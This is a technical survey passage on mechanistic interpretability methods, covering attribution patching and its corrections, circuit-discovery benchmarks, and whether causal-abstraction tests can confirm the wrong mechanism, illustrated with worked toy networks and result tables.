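The last factor is the gradient of the output at the normal value. If the component's value is a list of numbers, the researcher multiplies entry by entry and adds up the results. The procedure is:

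1. run the network on the normal input and save every component's value;
2. run it on the second input and save the values again;
3. make one backward pass through the first run, which gives the gradient for every component;
4. multiply each component's difference by its gradient.

The gradient estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of components. In the toy network y = 2p + r, changing p from 3 to 1 gives an estimate of (3 − 1) × 2 = 4, the same as exact patching. The estimate is also exact for the AND network at a = b = 1, where the gradient is 1 and each input scores 1. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of each connection by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

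Kramár and colleagues rank the components by estimated effect, then measure their actual effects by patching, starting with the highest-ranked. This exposes false positives, but a component whose estimate is too low may never be tested. They found that saturation and cancellation are two common causes of these false negatives.

### Saturation

A gradient describes only how the output changes near the normal value. In the OR network at a = b = 1, the ReLU's input is −1, and a small change in a or b leaves it below 0. The gradients for a and b are therefore both 0, and so are the estimates.

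Exact patching of one input also gives 0 here, so the gradient matches it exactly, but both methods miss the joint effect. The gradient estimate becomes wrong when the replacement value lies beyond the flat region. For example, if a were 2 and b were 0, the ReLU's input would again be −1 and the gradient 0, but setting a to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0.

Attention weights saturate in much the same way. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is higher by s. Softmax then gives the first position a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and its gradient with respect to s is 0.0025. If patching lowers s to 0, the weight falls by 0.498 to 0.5, but attribution patching estimates a drop of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015.

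A gradient estimate can also be too large. At s = 0, the gradient is 0.25, so the estimated increase in the weight from raising s to 6 is 1.5, although a weight cannot exceed 1. Exact patching of the top-ranked components would reveal the overestimate.

### Cancellation

Suppose a component raises the output by 3 directly and lowers it by 2.7 through its effect on a later component. Its total effect is 0.3. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, a tenth of the true value. When the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can therefore make the component look unimportant.

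To check whether this happened in practice, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effect by the total effect for three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with a direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

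### AtP\*

AtP\* adds a separate repair for each failure. For saturation, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. In the example, it would multiply the true drop in the weight, 0.498, by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two forward passes.

To reduce errors from cancellation, AtP\* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1. Suppose the model has three layers, with the component above in the first and its eraser in the third.

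| Layer blocked | Estimate |
|---|---|
| First (contains the component) | 0 |
| Second (plays no part) | 0.03 |
| Third (contains the eraser) | 3 |

The result is 3.03/2, or about 1.5. This is five times the true effect of 0.3, but the component now ranks high enough for a researcher to test it exactly.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with much less compute than the alternatives they tried, and AtP\* improved on it. Most of the improvement on attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often does not occur on the next. They therefore recommend using the full method for single pairs of prompts and leaving out GradDrop for larger sets. They judged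 the methods by how well they ranked components, so these results provide little evidence about how accurate the estimated sizes are.

Kramár and colleagues also propose a check for components that AtP\* still misses. The researcher patches random subsets of the low-ranked components and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with that of subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effects that remain hidden. If each subset includes each component with probability 0.1, an input of the OR network scores 0.1, because the other input is also patched in a tenth of the cases. Kramár and colleagues count such interactions as a small bias in the estimate, but that bias is useful to someone looking for overdetermination.

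### Averaging gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient over the path from the replacement value to the normal one. In the OR network, both inputs rise together from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so each equals t and the ReLU's input is 1 − 2t. The gradient for each input is 1 until t reaches 1/2 and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in each input, 1, gives a and b scores of 1/2 each.

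These are also the Shapley values. The AND network gives 1/2 each too, because its gradient is 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second.

The result depends on which components change along the path. If only a moves from 0 to 1 while b stays at 1, the ReLU in the OR network stays off along the whole path and a scores 0. With enough steps, changing one component alone gives the same score as exact patching, because adding up the rates of change gives the total change. Changing all the components together instead divides the total effect among them, which is a different measure from exact patching.

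Hanna and colleagues use the second version in EAP-IG, which scores connections. They blend the embeddings of the two inputs (the lists of numbers that encode their tokens) in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. They found that five steps were enough. In the OR network, the five points are t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the gradient is 1 at two of them, so each input scores 0.4 instead of 0.5. The inputs of the AND network score 0.6. The difference between 0.4 and 0.6 comes only from where the points lie, so it is not a sound way to tell OR from AND.

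The method's blended inputs also let researchers measure the effect of patching by how far the model's whole output distribution moves. Plain attribution patching gives no information with this measure, because the distance is 0 at the normal input, its lowest possible value, and so its gradient is 0 for every connection.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits, and on several they were more faithful. Circuits based on exact patching scores were sometimes more faithful than both. The EAP and EAP-IG circuits overlapped heavily with circuits researchers had found by patching. Hanna and colleagues conclude that a large overlap does not guarantee faithfulness, since a circuit can contain most of the right parts and still lack a connection that the behaviour needs.

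### Changing the backward pass

Softmax can also make components look unimportant by redistributing attention. Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores 4, 4 and 0 and values 4, 4 and 0. Its output is 3.96. Lowering the first score to 0 reduces the output only to 3.93, because the second position takes over most of the lost weight. Lowering the first two scores to 0 reduces it to 2.67. The gradient at each score is also small, so attribution patching estimates a drop of only 0.07 from lowering the first score to 0.

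Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that Joakim Edin and colleagues showed that this redistribution systematically biases gradient-based searches. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, changes the backward pass through softmax and normalisation to account for such interactions. The example resembles the OR network, and the small gradient is again close to the effect of changing one score alone. GIM should therefore be most useful for finding parts that matter jointly.

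RelP (relevance patching), by Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Under LRP's identity rule, the coefficient for a function f of one number z is f(z)/z instead of the slope at z. For tanh, which levels off at 1, the slope at z = 3 is 0.010, while the LRP coefficient is 0.995/3 = 0.332.

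| Replacement for z = 3 | True drop | Gradient estimate | LRP coefficient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.030 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.020 | 0.663 |

The coefficient is exact when the replacement is 0, because it is the average slope between 0 and z. For other replacements it can be too large, as in the second row, but it is less likely than the gradient to miss a saturated component altogether. Zhang and Wang list RelP among the methods that have improved the faithfulness of discovered circuits.

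### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang propose adding the next term of the Taylor series, which describes how the gradient itself changes. If δ = a′ − a is the change in a component and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

change in output ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

For y = a², with a falling from 3 to 1, the gradient term is 6 × (−2) = −12 and the second term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Their total, −8, is the exact change in y. Computing the second term takes one more backward pass for each component. Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first to flag unreliable estimates, with a threshold of 0.3. In this example the ratio is 4/12, or 0.33, so the estimate would be flagged.

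When the change is large, they divide it into several steps and calculate both terms at each one. This is how the methods do on the saturated attention weight from earlier:

| Method | Estimated drop in the weight |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.498 |
| Attribution patching | 0.015 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 0.059 |
| Curvature correction, five steps | 0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps, gradient at the start of each step nearest the normal value | 0.349 |
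| Integrated gradients, five steps, gradient at the midpoint of each step | 0.498 |

The warning works well here because the second term is three times the first, but one step of correction does not help much. The correction does nothing in the OR network, where the second derivative is 0 except at the point where the ReLU turns on. Zhang and Wang's analysis assumes smooth functions, which most current language models use.

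One study's main finding is that the error in gradient estimates comes mostly from the network after the component. The curvature of the whole downstream calculation was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the component's own curvature produced errors of over 750%, far worse than making no correction.

The methods were compared with exact patching of attention heads and other components. The figures below are average errors for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

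| Task and model | Attribution patching | GIM | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 18.07 | 54.71 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 34.07 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 30.56 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too slow |
| Factual recall, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71 | 77.68 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

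Here each component moves along its own path, so integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach exact patching as the number of steps grows. On IOI in GPT-2, both come close to it. On factual recall, they agree with each other but are still off by about 40%, which is puzzling. The path may need many more steps, or the estimates and the exact measurements may differ in some other way.

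Zhang and Wang tested GIM on 13 tasks, and it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of them. They do not treat this as evidence against using GIM for its intended purpose, which is to find faithful circuits rather than to score single components accurately.

The correction can improve the ranking of individual heads. Exact patching ranked one GPT-2 head 7th on IOI, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The warning flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On a sample from Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

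### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Measuring a component exactly also shows how wrong its estimate was. In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* used these errors to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. Its method, Guided-AP, exactly patches a small sample of components, chosen to include both high and low estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimates for all the others. It uses the rest of its budget of exact measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates.

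If the errors in a sample of five are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2, the method adds 0.2 to every unmeasured estimate. The mean error, 0.56, would be too large for most of them because of the one outlier.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending the same computing time on patching more of the top-ranked components. With 256 exact measurements for the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower on three tasks. It was 14% to 18% lower on Qwen3-32B. The correction needs a representative sample, because when they instead used the errors of the top-ranked components to correct the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine comparisons.

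These gains matter more for estimating sizes than for finding the most important neurons, because both approaches already found nearly all of the top ten. Adding the same number to the estimates for all unmeasured neurons also leaves their order unchanged, unless the researcher ranks them by absolute value.

A component's error often recurs on other prompts for the same task, so researchers can also learn a separate correction for each component and reuse it. For average effects on factual recall, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models without exact measurements on the new prompts. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias. They had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors on those prompts may not be typical.

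### Learning the scores

None of the corrections above changes the fact that exact patching of single components gives 0 to both inputs of the OR network. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, take a different approach and learn a ranking of components by testing groups of them. Each component has a score, which starts at 0. At each training step, the method:

1. picks a random number k of components to keep;
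2. turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with higher weights for higher scores;
3. sets each component to a blend of its normal value and its value on a second input, using its weight as the share of the normal value;
4. adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the blended model does better at giving the normal answer.

The method computes the weights by adding the same constant to every score and applying the logistic function. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for k = 1, and about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for k = 2. Every weight rises with k, so smaller circuits nest inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls in the method's name.

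Suppose we add a useless component n to the OR network, where a and b are both 1 normally and 0 on the second input. If k is 1, all three weights start at 1/3, so a and b are each 1/3 and y is 2/3. Raising the weight of a or b raises y, while raising the weight of n does not. Training therefore gives a and b higher weights than n, although exact patching gives all three a score of 0.

Arora and colleagues prove that, on average, one step of simple gradient descent gives a version of integrated gradients. Further training can account for how components behave in groups. The outcome of training depends on the loss the researcher chooses, which can reward either a strong correct answer or a close match to the original model.

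### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers long tested such methods on different tasks with different measures. *MIB* (2025) introduced a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with public leaderboards and a private test set. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a given variable. The circuit track uses IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and two sets of science questions, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion), although not every model is tested on every task.

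For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. It gives everything outside the circuit its values from a paired input and calculates faithfulness f from the logit difference, with the empty circuit at 0 and the full model at 1. It then summarises f over all sizes in two ways:

- **CPR** (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better.
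- **CMD** (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

Suppose a method's circuits have f = 0 until they include half of the model's connections, and f then rises linearly to 1 at the full model. The CPR is ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and the CMD is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits did about this badly, with CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

The benchmark also includes a model that researchers trained to do IOI with a known circuit. For this model, the score is the probability that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, and guessing would score 0.5. The other columns show CMDs.

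| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending internal values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
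| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across both measures. Its advantage over plain EAP was large on IOI in Qwen-2.5 but absent in several other columns. On most tasks, EAP also did better with replacement values from paired inputs than with averages or optimal constants, which is unsurprising because the benchmark's test uses paired inputs.

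Later entries improved on these baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Arora and colleagues report that Matryoshka attribution leads the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

These two figures are on the CPR scale, where a circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits' logit differences are several times the full model's, presumably because the circuits leave out components that oppose the correct answer. If f averages 5.6, its average distance from 1 is at least 4.6, so the circuits' CMD would be far worse than that of random circuits. Such circuits are useful for finding what promotes an answer, but they give a misleading picture of how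 the model balances the evidence for and against it.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that f has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide poor ones at others, and that small circuits hardly affect CPR, since all sizes below 10% make up only a tenth of the area. They propose another measure, compactness, which tracks how often the circuit favors the correct answer and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, Matryoshka attribution did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others.

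### When an intervention is the standard

The studies above use two different standards of truth. Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Zhang and colleagues all compare estimates with exact patching of single components. The benchmark replaces everything outside a circuit at once. The OR network at a = b = 1 shows how the choice can reverse a verdict:

| Method | Scores of a and b | Error against exact patching |
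|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, one input moving | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, both inputs moving | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 each |

The last method is the worst by the first standard but the best by the second, because only it would rank a and b above a useless component, and a circuit with neither of them fails. A low error against exact patching therefore means that an estimate closely matches exact patching, including where exact patching misses something. Kramár and colleagues make a similar point about self-repair. If self-repair makes a component's exact effect small, a method that also gives the component a low score counts as accurate.

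The model with a known circuit allows a check that does not require measuring an intervention. On this check, exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random, while the gradient methods that approximate it scored over 0.7. *MIB* suggests that exact patching may have scored poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately. Information flow routes, which involve no intervention, scored 0.71, the same as EAP-IG with blended inputs, despite scoring much worse on faithfulness in the trained language models. These results come from a single model, deliberately trained to have a circuit for one task, so the ranking may not carry over to other networks.

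## Can an explanation pass the tests and still describe the wrong mechanism?

To explain how a network reaches its output, researchers have to identify which components matter and what steps they carry out, such as one component checking whether two inputs match and a later one using the result. Researchers usually test an explanation by changing values inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts, but an explanation with the wrong steps can sometimes pass this test.

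### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes precise the claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for calculating each variable from others. A map τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's values, and a map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm abstracts the network if

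τ(network's values under i) = algorithm's values under ω(i)

for every intervention i in a chosen set. Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

A simplified version of their example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. The network calculates

p = |x₁ − x₂|, q = |x₃ − x₄|, y = 1 − |p − q|.

Two ReLUs can compute each absolute value, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first two inputs match, sets B₂ to 1 if the last two match, and returns 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. τ maps p = 0 to B₁ = 1 and p = 1 to B₁ = 0, and likewise maps q to B₂.

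The usual test is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it has on another input. In a network this is activation patching, but the researcher also makes the matching change in the algorithm. To patch p from the input (0, 1, 0, 0) into a run on (1, 1, 1, 0), the researcher would:

1. run both models on (1, 1, 1, 0), which gives p = 0, q = 1 and y = 0 in the network, and B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and an answer of 0 in the algorithm;
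2. run both on (0, 1, 0, 0), which gives p = 1 and B₁ = 0;
3. set p to 1 in the first network run, which changes y to 1;
4. set B₁ to 0 in the first algorithm run, which changes the answer to 1.

The two models agree. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the models agree. There are 256 ways to choose the two inputs here, and the models agree on all of them.

An abstraction leaves out detail. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) show that the standard kind can be decomposed into dropping variables, merging variables, and merging values of a variable. They also describe activation patching, path patching, causal scrubbing and distributed alignment search (DAS) using this theory, so a weakness in it could affect many methods.

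### Two inputs that always agree

Consider a network that only copies values:

x₃ = x₁, x₄ = x₂, x₅ = x₃.

x₁ determines the output, x₅, and x₂ has no effect on it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so the only inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Suppose an algorithm has three variables, where Y₂ copies Y₁ and Y₃ copies Y₂, and we match Y₁ with x₂, Y₂ with x₃ and Y₃ with x₅. In this explanation, x₂ is the cause of the output, although nothing connects x₂ to x₃.

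| Input | Intervention | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Set Y₂ and x₃ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set Y₂ and x₃ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | None | 0 | 1 |

The definition requires interventions only on the algorithm's middle variable, so the first four rows contain every test that could change anything. The explanation passes them all and fails only on inputs outside the stated set, such as (1, 0).

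Scores for single components would be partly right here. Patching x₃ from the other input changes the output by 1 and patching x₄ changes it by 0, so the scores correctly place x₃ on the route. The mistake is one step earlier, where none of these tests distinguishes x₁ from x₂. Path patching would distinguish them, because sending an altered value along the connection from x₁ to x₃ changes the output, and x₂ has no connection to x₃.

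A mechanistic explanation is supposed to get the intensional facts right, meaning how the network computes its output, and those facts let us predict its behaviour on new inputs. If we discover that a network adds its two inputs, we can predict its output for any pair of numbers. The explanation that names x₂ might seem adequate because it is meant for inputs where x₁ and x₂ are equal, and on those it predicts every output and the effect of every required intervention. But it would lead us to predict 0 for (1, 0), when the output is 1.

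A compromise is to attach the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation. Rejecting every explanation that holds only in typical cases would be too strict, because trained networks often rely on shortcuts that work on nearly all their usual inputs. The condition also makes clear that the explanation shouldn't be used on (1, 0). With the condition attached, the explanation predicts the output correctly, but it still describes the wrong mechanism, because x₂ doesn't cause the output on (1, 1).

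Adding (1, 0) to the tests exposes this mistake, but no finite list of inputs exposes every mistake. For example, the explanation y = 2p fits the first toy network only when x is at most 10. For any list of test inputs, someone can build a network that matches the explanation on those inputs but not on others. Testing a wider range of inputs therefore helps only if we also assume which departures from the explanation are plausible.

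### How many explanations fit one network?

More than one explanation may fit a network even when a researcher can test every input. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* compares two strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit first and then interprets it, while "what-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for a matching part of the network. The networks had learned simple Boolean functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Neither strategy gave a unique answer, and the researchers could match a single algorithm to the same network in more than one way.

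A network for XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, shows how this can happen. Let

u = ReLU(a − b), v = ReLU(b − a), s = ReLU(a + b), t = ReLU(a + b − 1),

y = ½(u + v) + ½(s − 2t),

and let the network answer 1 if y is above ¼. We can test a circuit by setting every other component to zero.

| Components kept | y on (0, 0) | y on (0, 1) | y on (1, 0) | y on (1, 1) | All answers correct? |
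|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| u and v | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | Yes |
| s and t | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | Yes |
| s | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | No |
| u | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | No |

Six of the 16 possible circuits answer every input correctly. The two smallest share no components and suggest different algorithms. The circuit with u and v checks whether only a or only b is active, while the circuit with s and t counts the active inputs and subtracts 2 if both are active. Even a single component can have two interpretations, since t could detect that both inputs are active or that their total has reached 2.

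Stricter tests rule out more candidates. If a circuit has to reproduce y itself rather than the final answer, only the full network passes. An interchange intervention also shows that u and v are not alone in recording whether the inputs differ. If they were, patching their values from (0, 0) into (1, 0) would change the answer to 0, but s still contributes ½ and the answer stays at 1. The explanation based on s and t fails the same test. Each pair is a backup for the other, so each explanation describes a real mechanism but leaves out the second one.

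Stricter tests may not show which explanation is correct in trained networks. In 2026, researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons to compute XOR, and found several subcircuits that answered all four inputs correctly. Adding noise to the inputs or scaling them up did not clearly separate the two best candidates. Changing the neurons that a subcircuit shared with the full network slightly favoured one of them. Setting neurons outside the subcircuits to extreme values changed the full network's behaviour so much that both candidates failed. Those outside neurons may matter after all, or the extreme values may have activated a pathway that the network does not normally use.

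*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that does this well, but understanding how the network works requires stricter criteria. In the XOR example, an engineer who trusted the circuit with u and v could predict every answer, but removing those two components would not disable the behaviour.

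### When the translation does the work

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an early answer required only that the system's states could be mapped to those of a computational model so that their transitions matched. A series of "triviality" arguments convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. David Chalmers therefore required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

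Geiger and colleagues also show that a translation can match a model to an algorithm even when the model skips one of the algorithm's steps. Suppose a model calculates B₁ as before but works out the final answer D directly from the four inputs, without calculating B₂. We can recover B₂ by checking whether B₁ and D are equal, so this model translates into the earlier algorithm without loss of information. But an intervention that changes B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed has to change D as well. On (1, 1, 1, 0), for example, B₁ is 1 and D is 0, so B₂ is 0. To change B₁ to 0 and keep B₂ at 0, we have to set D to 1, which means we write in the new answer ourselves instead of letting the model calculate it.

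DAS limits this freedom by looking for variables along directions in a layer's values. More generally, an alignment map φ rewrites a layer's values as a list of new variables. The researcher replaces one of these variables and uses the reverse map to return to ordinary values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

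1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in every layer.
3. Every layer has some values that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The abstraction in this theorem has to pass every interchange intervention, but not every intervention that someone could imagine.

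A small network shows why the theorem holds. Its inputs are a and b, its hidden values are h = (a, b), and its output is y = h₁ = a, so b has no effect. A different algorithm copies b to a variable V, then returns a if V equals b and 1 − a if it doesn't. In a normal run, V equals b, so this algorithm also returns a. If we take V from a run with a different b, its answer should flip.

Let φ map the hidden values to V and a second variable, W = 2a + b, which records both inputs. Patching V can create combinations of V and W that no input produces. Nothing restricts where the inverse of φ sends those combinations, so we can choose to send them to hidden values that give the right output.

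| a and b in the normal run | V from the other run | Algorithm's output | Hidden values we choose | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 3) | 0 |

The algorithm passes every interchange intervention, even though the network ignores b, because we built the algorithm into the map. Patching along a single direction could not pass them all. Changing b from 0 to 1 would push h₁ the same way whatever the value of a, but the algorithm requires the output to rise when a is 0 and fall when a is 1.

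Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. For the IOI task, they used an algorithm with one middle variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They compared it with Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model got better at the task.

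Flexible maps also removed apparent differences between layers. In a second experiment, small networks compared two pairs of inputs, as in the first example above but with four numbers in place of each bit. With linear maps, the results of the comparisons were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two, but with flexible maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three. The choice of map can therefore affect whether a researcher concludes that the network keeps a variable in particular layers or in all of them.

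The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data. One algorithm for the comparison task, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. The maps that succeeded also worked on test examples outside the training set, so they had not just memorised it. But in the IOI task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used entirely new names.

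Testing a map on new names is therefore a useful check, because an algorithm that tracks word order should work whatever the names are. A map that fails may have learned facts about particular names instead. Geiger and colleagues also think questions about which maps to allow are best studied together with generalisation and prediction.

Another remedy is to limit the maps. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, a researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this. There is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and linear maps could miss these. Using linear maps also doesn't guarantee that the explanation is correct. They sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, and a linear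 direction can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

### Substitute models with different steps

Some researchers replace part of a network with a simpler model and study that instead. A transcoder, for example, predicts a layer's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder may reach the right output by different steps from the layer it replaces. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't carry this risk because they describe only the values in a layer, not how the network calculates them.

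Olah trained transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately,

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

On varied data, the transcoder learned almost exactly these ReLUs. Olah then replaced 5% of the data with copies of a single point, with the first three inputs at 1 and the rest at 0. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this point and produced the whole output for it, although the original layer has no such feature. Training rewards a transcoder for using few features at once, and memorising the point lets it use one feature instead of three.

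To see what goes wrong, look at the first three inputs and suppose that the memorising feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. If it acts alone near the repeated point, the results are:

| Input | Original layer | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |

The outputs match on the repeated point, but the transcoder makes the second and third outputs depend on the first input. A researcher who used the transcoder to score inputs would get false positives for the original layer.

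The table also suggests the repair Olah made, which was to add a penalty for the squared difference between the original layer's Jacobian and the memorising feature's. A Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. At (1, 1, 1), the original layer's rate is 1 when the input and output have the same position and 0 otherwise. The memorising feature's rates are all 1. Six of the nine rates therefore differ by 1, so the squared difference is 6.

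With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features were still slightly off. A transcoder could also add features that are barely active but change quickly, which would correct the rates without correcting the mechanism. A perfect match may not even be desirable in a real model, because features there share neurons and some rates are probably side effects of the sharing. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and deserving low confidence.

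A transcoder for a single layer can go wrong only within that layer, because its inputs are the network's real values. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders relax this constraint, since their features can read from one layer and write directly to several later ones. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a Boolean toy model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaves the same way.

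For example, suppose a network checks whether three inputs are all 1 in two steps:

m = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = ReLU(m + c − 1).

A substitute could calculate y = ReLU(a + b + c − 2) directly and also reproduce m without using it. The substitute and the original network would then give the same values of m and y for all eight combinations of 0 and 1 as inputs. But if all three inputs are 1 and we set m to 0, y falls to 0 in the network and stays at 1 in the substitute. The score of 0 for m is therefore correct for the substitute but a false negative for the network. Researchers can catch this kind of mistake by repeating the intervention in the original network.

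### Stating what the evidence can decide

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state their claims in the language of causal inference. Each claim would specify:

- **the estimand**, which is the exact quantity the researcher wants to know;
- **the intervention class**, which is the set of changes the researcher can make;
- **the equivalence class**, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot tell apart.

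In the network with two equal inputs, the estimand could be the effect of x₂ on the output, and the intervention class could be changes to x₃ on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The equivalence class then includes both the explanation based on x₁ and the one based on x₂. Stating all three shows that these tests cannot determine the effect of x₂, and that an experiment varying x₁ and x₂ separately would determine it.

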